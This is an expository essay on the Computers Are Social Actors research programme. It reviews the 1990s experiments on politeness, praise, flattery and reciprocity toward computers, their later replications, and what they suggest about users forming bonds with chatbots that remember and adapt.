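# The Computers Are Social Actors Paradigm and Intimacy with Chatbots That Remember and Adapt

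## Social responses, emotional bonds and chatbots with memory

Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) is a research programme in communication and psychology based on the claim that people apply to computers the social rules they use with one another. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University began it in the early 1990s with experiments on ordinary desktop computers. Reeves and Nass (1996) later widened the claim into the "media equation", which holds that people respond to media as they respond to real people and places. Chatbots are now a harder case for the theory because they hold long conversations, draw on earlier ones and change their manner to suit the user, and some users say they feel close to these chatbots.

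Social responses to computers vary widely, as two examples show. One person works with a computer for ten minutes, then rates its performance more kindly on that computer than she would have on a different one. Another has talked every evening for a year with a companion chatbot, a conversational AI system that people use for an ongoing personal relationship. When the company updates the software, the chatbot's replies become less warm, and he grieves. CASA offers an explanation of the polite rating, but it is much less clear whether the same explanation applies to the grief.

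### Rules, cues and habits

The polite rating is a social response, meaning a reaction to a machine that follows a rule people use with one another. Doing a computer a favour because it has been helpful would be another example. The politeness rule is that people go easy on someone who asks about himself. Reeves and Nass explained it with a telephone call: if either of them rang a reader to ask how she liked their book, she would probably say it was fine, but she might be franker if somebody else rang.

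A rule like this is a social heuristic, a quick way of dealing with others that a simple cue can trigger. It saves thought and usually works, because until recently nearly all questions came from people.

A social cue is a feature that suggests a social partner, such as words, a voice or taking turns. Jaime Banks, a Syracuse University professor who studies human-machine interaction, told Newsday that today's chatbots "are giving off social cues". In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) proposed that a face, eye gaze, a gesture, a human-sounding voice or a humanlike shape can each evoke a social response by itself. They ranked language lower, because its effect depends on how warm or informal it is, but held that a machine's responsiveness can also be enough by itself. If this ranking is right, a text-only chatbot, which has no face or voice,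 must evoke social responses mostly through the way it answers.

A social script is a remembered sequence of what to do in a familiar kind of encounter. A restaurant customer, for example, waits for a table, reads the menu, orders, eats and asks for the bill. Mindlessness, a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer, means acting on such a habit while ignoring information that does not fit it, as when a waiter says "enjoy your meal" and the customer answers "you too". Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) stressed that mindless behaviour looks just like thoughtful action, although the person is following prior scripts and not processing new information.

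People can act mindlessly in this sense while knowing the facts. The customer knows that the waiter is not about to eat, and someone can likewise know that a computer has no feelings and still be polite to it. Nass and Moon (2000) therefore classed politeness and reciprocity toward computers as overlearned social behaviours, habits so well practised that people perform them without deciding to.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that is not human, as when a driver calls her car stubborn. The word has caused some confusion in this field. In an early talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) summed up his experiments by saying that "computer-sophisticated individuals exhibit anthropomorphism". Eight years later, Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation of such findings because by then they used the word to mean a sincere belief that the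 computer has human traits.

Kim and Sundar's *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012) revived the term as "mindless anthropomorphism", in which users judge a computer in human terms without consciously thinking of it as human. Kim and Sundar found evidence for this by varying whether a health website had a humanlike figure and how interactive the site was. Lombard and Xu accept both mindful and mindless anthropomorphism. Readers therefore learn very little from the claim that chatbot users "anthropomorphise" unless it is clear whether the writer means a belief or a habit.

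### What makes a bond

Intimacy is closeness that builds as one person discloses something and feels understood, accepted and cared for by the other. For example, a woman tells a friend that she is afraid of losing her job, the friend understands why, and the woman says more next time. Intimacy can come and go quickly, as when two strangers on a night train tell each other a great deal and never meet again.

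An affective bond is a lasting emotional tie to one particular partner. A friendship of twenty years is usually one. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth gave the standard definition, under the name "affectional bond", in *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989). She described it as a fairly long-lasting tie to somebody who matters "as a unique individual" and whom nobody else could replace. Someone with such a bond wants to stay close to the other person, takes pleasure in reunion, tends to feel distress at an unexplained separation, and would grieve at a permanent loss.

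Attachment is a bond in which a person turns to the partner for security and comfort, and with that support can go off confidently to do other things. For example, a toddler runs back to her father when a dog barks, then sets out again. A mother's tie to her baby is a bond, but Ainsworth does not count it as an attachment because a mother does not normally look to her baby for security.

Four features, then, separate a bond from a single social response:

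1. It lasts across encounters. The polite rating ends with the questionnaire.
2. It ties the person to one partner, and another that does the same job will not simply do instead.
3. The person seeks the partner out in distress.
4. Losing the partner hurts.

Strictly, seeking comfort is what distinguishes attachment, and a tie with only the other three features would still be a bond. Whether one partner can be swapped for another also needs careful treatment. In the CASA politeness experiments, people were kinder about a machine when it asked about itself than when a different machine asked. Their politeness was therefore directed at a particular machine, but that is very different from minding if another machine replaced it the next day.

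This standard does not require the chatbot to feel anything. Ainsworth pointed out that a relationship belongs to two parties, whereas a bond belongs to the individual who has it. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that the user's perception of being in a relationship is what counts, and that whether the AI system reciprocates is largely irrelevant. Drawing on the psychology of human relationships, they list three features that users might need to perceive: interdependence (each party's behaviour affects the other's outcomes), irreplaceability and continuity. The last two match the first two features of a bond. Their list omits comfort and grief, the features that most plainly distinguish the grieving user from the polite one.

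People reacted strongly to conversational programs before CASA. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. It could answer the statement "Men are all alike" with "In what way?" His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Kirk and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that basic rules can evoke attachment, which seems too strong. Her wish for privacy suggests she was ready to disclose something, but such a short conversation cannot show that she would have returned to ELIZA in distress or missed it afterwards. Figueroa-Torres (2024) recounts in *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology* that the reactions to ELIZA turned Weizenbaum into a strong critic of AI and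 of the dependency it might create.

### How a chatbot remembers and adapts

Chatbots of the 1990s still worked much as ELIZA had. Figueroa-Torres describes this line of programs as using keyword matching and predefined sets of responses. The program looked for a word in what the user typed and picked a reply that a programmer had written. The computers in the CASA experiments did less, since they mostly presented text that the researchers had prepared. Such machines could produce friendly text but could not learn about the person using them.

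Present-day chatbots run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and generate each reply from scratch. Several mechanisms can make these replies seem to come from a partner who knows the user.

The simplest form of memory is the current conversation. With each new message, the software also sends the model the earlier messages, up to a limit called the context window. This lets the chatbot refer to something the user mentioned twenty minutes ago. The conversation does not change the model itself.

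Persistent memory is the ability to use information from earlier conversations in later ones. The software usually stores text outside the model, either as short notes about the user or as old messages it can search. When a new message arrives, the software gives it to the model along with any stored text that looks relevant. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes both "saved memories", which the user has asked ChatGPT to keep, and "chat history", which is insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats. The company's help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, explains that if a user once said he likes Thai food, ChatGPT may take this into account when he asks what to have for lunch. The page also warns that ChatGPT does not remember every detail. Users can switch off either kind of memory.

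Stored notes go stale. A note that someone is looking for work is wrong once she has found a job. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a background process it calls "dreaming", which combines information from many past conversations into an up-to-date picture of the user. A new version released in June 2026 revises memories as time passes, according to Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, and OpenAI planned to extend it from paying subscribers to free users within weeks. With changes this fast, the literature can date quickly. Kirk and colleagues wrote that sessions with AI systems typically started anew, and that the lack of memory and of adaptation to the user limited any sense of a relationship. Much of that obstacle is now gone, at least for ChatGPT.

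A persona is a character that the chatbot maintains, often because the user has written instructions for it. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. It found that 28% had told their chatbot how to treat and respond to them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality.

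Developers also train chatbots on human preferences. People compare alternative replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. This makes a chatbot better at working out what a user wants, and can also make it warmer and more agreeable. Adaptation is a change in a chatbot's content or manner in response to a particular user. Preference training happens before the user arrives and shapes the model for everyone, so it is not adaptation, however personal the result may feel.

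It is hard for users to tell from a conversation why a chatbot seems to know them. One participant in the Elon survey wrote that AI "has learned me", in an answer that the Imagining the Digital Future Center published. That feeling might come from stored notes, instructions the user typed and forgot, or an attentive manner the chatbot shows every user.

### How many people use AI this way

The share of people who use AI companions depends heavily on what counts as companionship. The Imagining the Digital Future Center classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", a broad category covering anyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, one of them amusement. Among these users, 66% had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, 20% had turned to one when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Rainie and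 Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 companion users in May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points.

The figure may be higher among young people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% said they used AI as a companion. In most countries, these users most often rated the companionship "medium", though nearly half of Australian users called it high quality, compared with 12% of Polish users.

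The Elon figures give some idea of how many users go beyond casual use. Elements of intimacy are fairly common among companion users: 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, 43% felt that it understood them as a person, and 36% agreed that it cared about their well-being. Signs of a bond are less common. About half said that talking to AI helped them feel better when they were stressed or upset, but only 31% considered their chatbot a friend, or roughly one in twelve of all adult internet users. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

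Even the 24% may not have a bond with any particular chatbot. The question was about AI in general, so the responses don't distinguish people who would miss one chatbot from people who would be content with any other. The written answers show both attitudes. One respondent would drop the current tool for a better one "with zero emotional response", while another calls ChatGPT "Bestie" and counts it as a friend.

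To explain why people rate a computer politely, CASA needs only a cue, an overlearned social rule and a moment's inattention to the fact that the partner is a machine. To cover the grieving chatbot user as well, it would have to explain why someone comes back for a year, wants only that chatbot, turns to it when upset and mourns when it changes. It would also have to explain how inattention could last so long when the user has had a year to notice that he is talking to software. A bond may simply be the sum of many social responses, in which case the theory needs only time and better cues. If it is not, something else must also contribute, perhaps habits that people have learned from machines, the psychology of attachment or a knowing decision to play along.

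## The experiments of the 1990s and what they found

Most of the evidence for CASA comes from adapting earlier social science experiments. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass described the method, in a form they admitted was simplified, as crossing out words. A researcher finds a social science rule about how people treat one another, crosses out one of the people and writes in "computer". She makes the same change to the description of the original experiment, so that a computer takes one person's part, and then runs the experiment to see whether the rule still holds. One of their examples was flattery. Psychologists had observed students whom a tutor praised, and in the new version the tutor would be a computer.

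Every participant in such an experiment uses a computer. The researchers vary one detail between groups that should matter if the computer were a person, such as whether it asks about itself or about another machine. If the groups then respond differently in the direction the rule predicts, the researchers count this as a social response. The comparison with real people comes from the older literature. None of the experiments below replaced the computer with a human partner, so they could not measure whether people react to a computer as strongly as to a person.

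### The politeness experiment

Nass, Steuer and Tauber presented the politeness experiment in a 1994 conference paper that covered five short studies. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) published the full report as *Are people polite to computers?* The procedure is easy to follow in Heyselaar's (2023) *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, which repeated the experiment.

Thirty Stanford undergraduates took part, ten in each of three groups. Each student began with a tutoring session at a computer that showed only text and buttons. It presented 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and after each one the student indicated how much she already knew about it. The experimenter had told students that the computer would choose facts from a stock of 1,000 to suit their knowledge. In fact, everyone read the same 20 facts in the same order.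 The researchers wanted students to feel that they were interacting with the computer and not just reading from it. The best-known CASA experiment therefore already involved adaptation, but only as a cover story. Because all the students heard the same story, the results cannot show whether it made any difference.

Students then took a test of twelve multiple-choice questions, such as what percentage of Americans marry their high school prom date. They believed that each question had a correct answer, but the researchers had not set any. The computer went through the questions one by one, told every student that she had got the same eight right, and praised its own teaching. A typical message ended "this computer performed extremely well". The praise made it obvious that the polite opinion of the computer would be a favorable one. Otherwise the researchers kept the program as impersonal as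 they could. It displayed "this computer" where a person would say "I", and did not use the student's name or mention feelings.

Finally, each student rated the sessions on a list of adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "helpful". One group did this on the computer that had just taught them, another on an identical computer elsewhere, and a third on paper.

Students who stayed at the same computer rated it 5.6 out of 10 on average, while those who had moved to the other computer rated the first one 4.5. The gap was large for so small a change. Based on the effect size that Heyselaar quotes, the choice of machine asking the questions accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the ratings.

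Politeness should also make answers more alike, because people who hide their real opinions tend to say the same pleasant thing. The researchers measured how much the students' ratings of each adjective varied. As they had predicted, ratings given on the same computer varied less, with an average standard deviation of 2.0, compared with 2.5 on the different one. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statistical test treated the 21 adjectives as separate observations although the same twenty people had supplied all the ratings.

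Walking over to another machine might itself have lowered the ratings. The paper questionnaire was meant to address this, and students who used it also gave less favourable and more varied answers. But paper differs from a screen in other ways, as the original report acknowledged. Both comparison groups also turned away from the screen that had just displayed the praise, so the praise may have been less fresh in their minds. Politeness is a good explanation of the ratings, but the experiment does not quite rule out others.

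The 1999 report also included a version with recorded voices. In Nass, Moon and Carney's summary, another thirty people showed the same pattern. Reeves and Nass concluded that voices had made the interaction no more social than text. If they were right, a chatbot could prompt social responses with typed words alone. But with about ten people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference between voice and text.

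The published accounts of the experiment don't match perfectly. Reeves and Nass describe 22 participants in two groups and put the paper questionnaire in a separate experiment, whereas the 1999 report describes a single text-based study with three groups. Heyselaar treats the 1994 paper and the 1999 report as accounts of the same experiment. Readers should therefore not count the conference paper, the book and the journal article as three independent confirmations of the politeness finding.

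### Praise, criticism and voices

People usually give less weight to boasting than to a compliment from somebody else. If they treat computers as social actors, they should judge praise from a computer the same way. Nass, Steuer and colleagues (1994) tested this in *Machines, Social Attributions, and Ethopoeia*. "Ethopoeia" was their word for responding to a computer as if it had a self.

In their first study, 22 students went through identical tutoring and testing sessions, after which the computer either praised or criticised its own performance. Students whose computer praised itself found it more helpful and responsive, and thought it had contributed more to their scores. This result alone is not very surprising, since the students may simply have taken the computer's evaluation as information about how well the program worked.

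In the second study, with 44 students, either the computer that had done the tutoring or a different one praised or criticised the tutoring. Students found praise from the other computer more believable and friendlier than self-praise. They found a computer friendlier when it criticised itself than when it criticised another. They also judged critical computers to be smarter than complimentary ones, as people do with human reviewers.

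Some of these findings have a sensible non-social explanation. An independent check is better evidence than a device's report on itself, so people would be right to trust a separate thermometer over a heater's own display. The friendliness ratings are harder to explain this way, because a heater is not being modest when it displays an error message or unkind when it reports a fault in another heater.

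An earlier conference paper by the same group, *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), reported similar rules for praise and criticism, and that people treated different voices as distinct agents. A change of recorded voice may therefore be enough for people to respond as if to "somebody else." The same principle could help explain why a user might regard a chatbot as one partner on both her phone and her laptop, although the 1993 study did not test anything like that.

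People also applied gender stereotypes to computers with voices. Nass, Moon and Green (1997) had 40 people use computers whose male or female voices were the only cue to gender, and found all three stereotypes they tested for. According to Nass and Moon's 2000 review, participants rated a female-voiced tutor as more informative about love and relationships, and a male-voiced one as more informative about computers. They found praise more convincing from a male voice, and thought a female-voiced evaluator less friendly than a male-voiced one that made the same comments.

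The researchers had not misled anyone about where the voices came from, so the result is hard to attribute to a belief that a man or a woman was inside the machine. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, Jones and Zellou found no such effect with a modern tutoring app, so the result may no longer hold. The original result also shows that the social rules people apply to computers are not limited to good manners.

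### Computers as teammates

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) gave 56 students a standard exercise called the Desert Survival Problem. Each student ranked twelve items, such as a flashlight, a plastic raincoat and two quarts of vodka, by how useful they would be for surviving in the desert. The student then exchanged typed remarks about each item with a computer and ranked the items again.

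The program generated the computer's supposed opinions by taking the student's own ranking and moving each item according to a fixed rule, so its ranking differed from every student's to the same degree. Its remarks about the items were also the same for everyone.

The experiment varied labels and interdependence, two things that help people form teams. Half of the students belonged to the "blue team" and worked with the "blue computer", while each of the others was a "blue individual" who worked with a "green computer". To vary interdependence, the experimenters told half of the students that they would get the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count.

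Interdependence affected everything the researchers measured. Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, saw themselves as more similar to the computer and more cooperative with it, and were more open to its influence. They thought its information was better and friendlier. They also moved their final rankings closer to the computer's, so their behaviour changed as well as their questionnaire answers.

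The label had no detectable effect on any measure, although psychologists had found that badges and a sign on the door could be enough to make people listen to their human teammates. The label was the most purely social cue in the experiment. The cue that worked, a shared grade, gave students a practical reason to take the computer's advice seriously, whatever they thought the computer was. Nass and colleagues suggested that a label might work among people only when it leads them to feel interdependent. That would preserve the parallel between human and computer teammates, but they had not tested it.

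Self-interest doesn't explain everything, since a shared grade gives students no reason to find the same sentences friendlier. Still, a student who hopes the computer does well may feel warmer toward everything about it. The researchers noted that all their questionnaire scales arguably measured a single positive or negative feeling.

### Personalities, flattery and favours

Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, gave computers either a dominant or a submissive manner. The dominant computer made assertions and gave commands, displayed high confidence, and always went first. The submissive computer presented the same information as questions and suggestions, displayed low confidence, and went second. The two differed mainly in wording, but also in confidence level and turn order, although researchers sometimes describe the change as one of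 wording alone.

The 48 participants had already taken a personality test that classed them as dominant or submissive, and the researchers assigned them to computers at random. Participants recognised their computer's intended personality. They rated a computer as warmer and more competent if its manner was like their own, though they rated neither type of computer higher overall on either quality. They also found the interaction with a similar computer more satisfying and were more pleased with their own performance.

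This is probably the 1990s result that comes closest to a chatbot with a customised persona, because the benefit came from the match between the user and the computer's manner. All the text was written in advance, and the computer kept the same manner throughout, unlike in a related experiment where it changed. The experiment showed that users find a good match pleasant, but not that a computer becomes more attractive as it learns about them.

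In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) studied flattery from computers. Their 41 participants worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received one of three kinds of feedback: praise they believed was sincere, praise they knew was unrelated to their performance (flattery), or neutral comments. Flattered participants felt better, thought they had performed better, enjoyed the interaction more and liked the computer more than those who received neutral comments. They responded much like the participants who thought the praise was sincere.

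*The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, Nass's later book for general readers, describes people as happily accepting praise even when the computer had generated it at random. Flattery is therefore a good example of a response that can persist when people know the facts. It is a less clear example of people applying a social rule, because the praise was not compared with pleasant words from a source that nobody could mistake for a partner. A fortune cookie, for instance, can also cheer people up.

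*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested whether the rule that people should help those who have helped them extends to computers. Its 76 participants did two tasks that seemed unrelated. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information the participant needed, and returned either very useful or mediocre results. In the second, a computer asked the participant to help it by comparing colours on the screen, supposedly so that it could build a palette to match human perception. Participants could do as many comparisons as they liked. Half did them on the computer that had run the search, and the others on an identical one.

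Participants who had received useful results completed an average of 11.0 comparisons for the computer that had helped them, while those who moved to a different computer completed 5.9. The first group also spent longer on the task, about 104 seconds compared with 60, and reported feeling happier. There was some evidence of retaliation too. After mediocre results, people made more mistakes when they worked for the unhelpful computer than when they worked for a different one.

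Fogg and Nass also reported that the people who returned the favour did better work, with an average of 4.47 correct against 3.19 for the others. It is unclear whether the result shows this. If the scores are simple counts, the people who returned the favour did more comparisons but got a smaller share of them right, about 41% against 54%.

Useful help alone could not explain the extra effort, since both groups had received it. Switching machines could not explain it either, since the pattern changed when the first computer had been unhelpful. Gratitude could explain the results, but so could something less social, a reasonable guess about which computer works well. Someone who has just seen a computer find good information has reason to think that it works well and that its palette is worth improving. She knows less about the one across the room, even if it looks the same.

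The favours study gets closer to a relationship than the politeness study does. What happened in the first task affected how people treated the computer in the second, so they were in some sense keeping track of their history with that particular machine. But only the people remembered that history, and it covered just two tasks.

### What the participants said

Reeves and Nass deliberately chose experienced computer users for the politeness experiments. All of them used a computer daily, and many wrote programs. If novices had been polite, a sceptic could have said that they were confused about what computers are. But experience in the early 1990s was limited. The original researchers described it as extensive use of e-mail and word processing, and Heyselaar points out that this would not have accustomed anyone to a computer that behaved socially.

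After the experiment, the researchers explained what they had predicted. All the participants said confidently that they had not changed their ratings to be polite to a computer and never would. No one had guessed that the experiment was about politeness. The students in the praise and criticism studies also said that rules about boasting and compliments should not apply to machines, even though their own ratings had followed those rules.

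Denials of this kind became an important part of the case for CASA. They show that the participants did not openly believe that a computer has feelings that could be hurt. Reeves and Nass also concluded that the responses were unconscious and automatic, but that claim needs separate evidence, because a student might have been a little generous without noticing, or might have noticed and been too embarrassed to tell a researcher.

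Reeves and Nass also used the interviews somewhat inconsistently. They didn't accept that participants knew whether they had been polite. Yet when participants said they had not been playing along, or thinking about the programmer who wrote the software, Reeves and Nass took these answers as evidence against both explanations. If people cannot report why they rated a computer kindly, their answers alone cannot establish what they were thinking.

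Reeves and Nass had a better argument, at least against the idea that people were being polite to the programmer. People who used two computers all assumed that the same person had programmed both. If they had been sparing the programmer's feelings, they should have been just as polite on the second computer, but they were less polite.

### How far the results reach

By 1996 the project had 35 studies, including many on film and television. From these, *The Media Equation* made the very broad claim that all people respond socially to media, automatically and without awareness. Reeves and Nass thought this rule needed few qualifications. They wrote that people could override it by thinking, but only with effort, and not when they were tired or distracted.

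In a review of *The Media Equation*, Paul Dourish, then a researcher at Apple, accepted the results but questioned whether they justified the conclusion Reeves and Nass drew from them. His main example was an experiment on television. Some viewers watched news and entertainment clips on a set labeled a "news and entertainment television". Others watched the same news clips on a "news television" and the same entertainment clips on an "entertainment television". The specialist sets earned higher ratings, and Reeves and Nass took this to mean that people trust specialists even when the specialist is a television.

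Dourish thought the result might reflect American broadcasting more than any social response to a machine, since viewers may reasonably expect a dedicated news service to make better news. Reeves and Nass had considered a similar explanation and run a second experiment, which suggested that viewers were thinking of specialist networks and not of the television sets. They concluded that the network was the medium and that the media equation still held. Dourish thought this missed the point, because viewers can apply what they know about how networks produce news without treating a network as a person.

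Dourish argued more generally that an object can have social meaning without being a social actor. A person may crumple up a newspaper after reading an annoying article, or see a closed office door and decide not to knock. He also doubted that the rules meant the same thing once researchers had taken them out of everyday life, and thought that a laboratory, with its own roles for experimenter and subject, was an odd place to study ordinary social behaviour.

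The objection is strong where the cue also gives people practical information, as with the sign on the television, the shared grade in the teammate study and, to a lesser extent, the useful search in the favours study. It is weaker against the politeness experiment, because the two computers were identical and it made no practical difference which one collected the ratings. The stereotyping of voices is also hard to explain as good sense.

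Together, the experiments are good evidence that differences between conditions often followed a social pattern. In some, people treated a computer differently because of a detail that should have been irrelevant to a tool. This was a real discovery, and it did not depend on sophisticated software. But the word "equation" implies that people respond to computers exactly as they respond to other people. The method could not establish that, because even slight politeness toward a computer would produce a difference between the two groups.

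Later studies that compared people and computers directly found that people can treat a computer socially, but less so than they treat a person. In Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), participants did more to engage and appease an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. Shechtman and Horowitz likewise found that people behaved differently in conversation when they thought their partner was a person.

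The small samples are another reason for caution. Heyselaar calculated that reliably detecting a medium-sized difference between two groups takes about 64 people per group, but the text-based politeness study had only ten per group. Small studies can detect a very large effect, but those that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the effect's size. The gap between 5.6 and 4.5 is therefore a poor guide to how polite people are to computers in general, and a much larger replication did not reproduce it.

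The experiments were also short. The teammate study took about 50 minutes, which Nass and colleagues contrasted with yelling at a car. That is a fairly long time for a social response but very little for an affective bond, and none of these studies had participants meet the same computer a second time. The researchers measured ratings, conformity and help with a small task. Even the group's studies of self-disclosure, which come closer to intimacy, looked at what people would tell a computer and not at whether they would miss it. Participants in the politeness experiment were not asked whether they would mind if another NeXT computer replaced the one they had used.

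## What later tests confirmed and what they did not

By Heyselaar's account, her 2022 study was the first direct repeat of the famous politeness experiment, almost thirty years after the original. The theory may have discouraged earlier attempts. Reeves and Nass held that people respond socially to computers because human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially. On that view, the effect should not change in thirty years, because brains do not evolve that quickly.

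### The politeness experiment repeated

Heyselaar recruited 132 people, mostly women in their early twenties, through Radboud University in the Netherlands. They went through the same session as the Stanford students. Afterwards, 74 of them entered their ratings of the computer on that same computer, and 58 entered theirs on an identical one in the next room.

Both groups gave it 5.7 out of 10. Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, was −0.03, so the difference was practically zero and, if anything, opposite to the prediction. Answers also varied about as much on the same computer as on the different one, with average standard deviations of 2.2 and 2.1, so the other sign of politeness was missing too.

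With groups of this size, the margin of error puts d between roughly −0.4 and 0.3. The Stanford gap was well over one standard deviation, so the new result rules out an effect close to that size. The test could still have missed a small politeness effect.

Heyselaar's explanation is that a machine that commented on its own teaching was new to the Stanford students. People tend to rate new technology generously at first, and she thinks they were also more willing then to credit a computer with some agency. To support this, she sorts earlier studies by how new their technology was. Researchers found social responses to a voice-activated navigation system in 2005, to a lost robot asking for help in 2016 and to the voice assistant Alexa, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021.

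Heyselaar's sorting of technologies into familiar and new is not very convincing, because she did it after the results were known and oddly counted a chatbot as familiar in 2003 but a talking navigation system as new in 2005. Generosity toward new technology also does not explain the politeness finding. It should raise a computer's ratings wherever people give them, but the finding was a gap between ratings given on two identical machines. Only her further suggestion, that people once saw more agency in computers, would explain such a gap.

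The original result may also have been largely due to chance, since the groups were very small. Heyselaar writes in her title that CASA "no longer applies" to desktop computers, but her data are equally consistent with an effect that has faded and one that was always small or absent.

Heyselaar concedes two other possible explanations. One is that she used a different model of computer, because she could not obtain the original. The other is that people who are used to cloud storage may have assumed that the first computer had access to what they typed on the second, and so may have been polite on both. The ratings slightly support this second explanation, since both her groups gave ratings close to the 5.6 of the polite Stanford students and well above the 4.5 of the franker ones. But Dutch students in 2022 could differ from Stanford students in the 1990s for many other reasons. Heyselaar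 left out the paper questionnaire, which would have helped test this explanation because participants would not expect a computer to have access to what they wrote on paper.

Her result is weak evidence about chatbots, because the program was deliberately impersonal, while a chatbot says "I" and answers what the user has just written. The comparison also applies poorly to chatbots, since someone who moves from a phone to a laptop still has the same chatbot. Heyselaar predicts, but has not shown, that people will stop treating today's chatbots and robots as social actors once these become ordinary. Her experiment counts more heavily against the strongest claim in *The Media Equation*, that everyone responds this way automatically, whatever their experience. If that were true, participants should still have treated a desktop computer as a social actor.

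Writers on language models still often start from the older claim. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) repeats Reeves and Nass's claim that people unconsciously apply social rules to computers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, bases its discussion of politeness on CASA and cites as support the finding that some models give worse answers to rude prompts. That finding is about the models, which have learned from human writing how conversations go when one side is rude, and is not evidence about whether users follow social rules.

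### Other machines and other rules

Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich ran the politeness test with a robot. Each of 107 students, most of them men, talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot that an operator in another room secretly controlled. Pepper asked about pets and favourite colours and said it wanted to paint the laboratory walls glitter-pink. The students then rated Pepper aloud, giving their answers to Pepper itself, a different robot or a tablet computer.

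The students' ratings of Pepper did not differ significantly depending on who asked for them. On a five-point scale, they gave Pepper 3.05 for likability when it asked about itself, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet did. The lower rating with the other robot is in the direction CASA predicts, and the study was too small to rule out a real effect. But the tablet should have drawn the frankest answers, and its ratings were the highest. The conversation may have been too pleasant to call for white lies. Pepper also referred to itself as "robot 1" when it asked the questions, which probably weakened any politeness effect.

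Other versions of the test gave mixed results. In *It doesn't matter what you are!*, von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010) count an experiment with MAX, a life-sized animated character, as a successful replication. The 63 participants rated MAX as more competent when it asked about itself than when they filled in a questionnaire beside it, but they rated it no higher on friendliness, naturalness or dominance. Carolus and colleagues tested 108 people with smartphones and found no difference between ratings given on the same phone and ratings given on another laboratory phone. People rated the laboratory phone more harshly when they answered on their own phones. The researchers attributed this to people feeling closer to a device they owned, though owners may also have been comparing the laboratory phone with a better one.

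In a small website study with 72 people, Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula varied both the computer and the website. Ratings depended on the website and not on the computer, though the effect was only just distinguishable from zero. If it is real, people had come to think of the software, rather than the computer, as their partner. Heyselaar's participants might then have seen her two identical computers, which ran the same program, as a single partner, so they would have had no other partner to be frank with.

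Tests of reciprocity have also had mixed results. In *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) had a computer help students with the desert survival problem. The helpful version appeared to search a large database for 22 seconds, offered relevant facts and led to a score of 47 out of 50. The unhelpful version stopped searching after two seconds, offered trivia and led to a score of 13. The computer then asked students to rank colours by brightness to help it learn how people see them, and each set they ranked counted as a favour. Among 54 students, those who got good help did no more favours than those who got bad help.

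The later study is weaker evidence against Fogg and Nass than it seems. They mainly compared people who returned to the computer that had helped them with people who moved to another one, but everyone in the later study stayed at the same machine. The computer also told participants that if it developed the best colour program, all the machines in the laboratory would get it, so the favour was not for that computer alone. The researchers also excluded seven people for doing an extremely large number of favours, which is a common way to treat outliers, but these may have been the most interesting participants in a study of generosity.

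Chiasson (2004), in *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children*, tested praise, team membership and politeness with children and adults, and found little evidence that any of them affected the children. The children responded positively whatever the software did, and a questionnaire can't show a difference if nearly everyone gives top marks. Chiasson considered this kind of problem as a possible explanation, but also that the effects were small or did not exist. Chiasson and Gutwin (2005) add, in a conference paper on the praise and team experiments, that adults were influenced in only a few cases. The two works probably describe the same experiments, so they should not be counted as separate evidence.

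Hyde, Kiesler and colleagues (2014), in *Conversing with children*, observed behaviour and got a more favourable result. Children talked, looked and gestured in the same way with a cartoon character as with a person on video, even when they preferred the person. The results may differ because a cartoon that holds a conversation gives a child far more to respond to than a line of printed praise does.

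The most recent repeat, *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), closely follows a 2019 experiment by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen in which a brand's chatbot used either businesslike wording or wording that sounded more like a person talking. The humanlike wording again gave users a stronger sense of being with somebody, which in turn improved their opinion of the brand. The effects were generally smaller than in 2019, and the wording had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed. So wording alone still has some influence on people who have had years to get used to chatbots. But the experiment measured users' impressions and, unlike the politeness and favours experiments, did not test whether people would follow a social rule even if that meant being less honest or making more effort.

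### Experience with computers

*The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) reports that experienced computer users show more social responses than inexperienced users, the opposite of what we would expect if novelty produced those responses. In earlier work with Wiles, Johnson and Gardner had found that flattery from a computer affected experienced users much as flattery from people does, while inexperienced users did not show this pattern. They argue that practice makes people more mindless when using a computer, and so more likely to follow a misleading cue.

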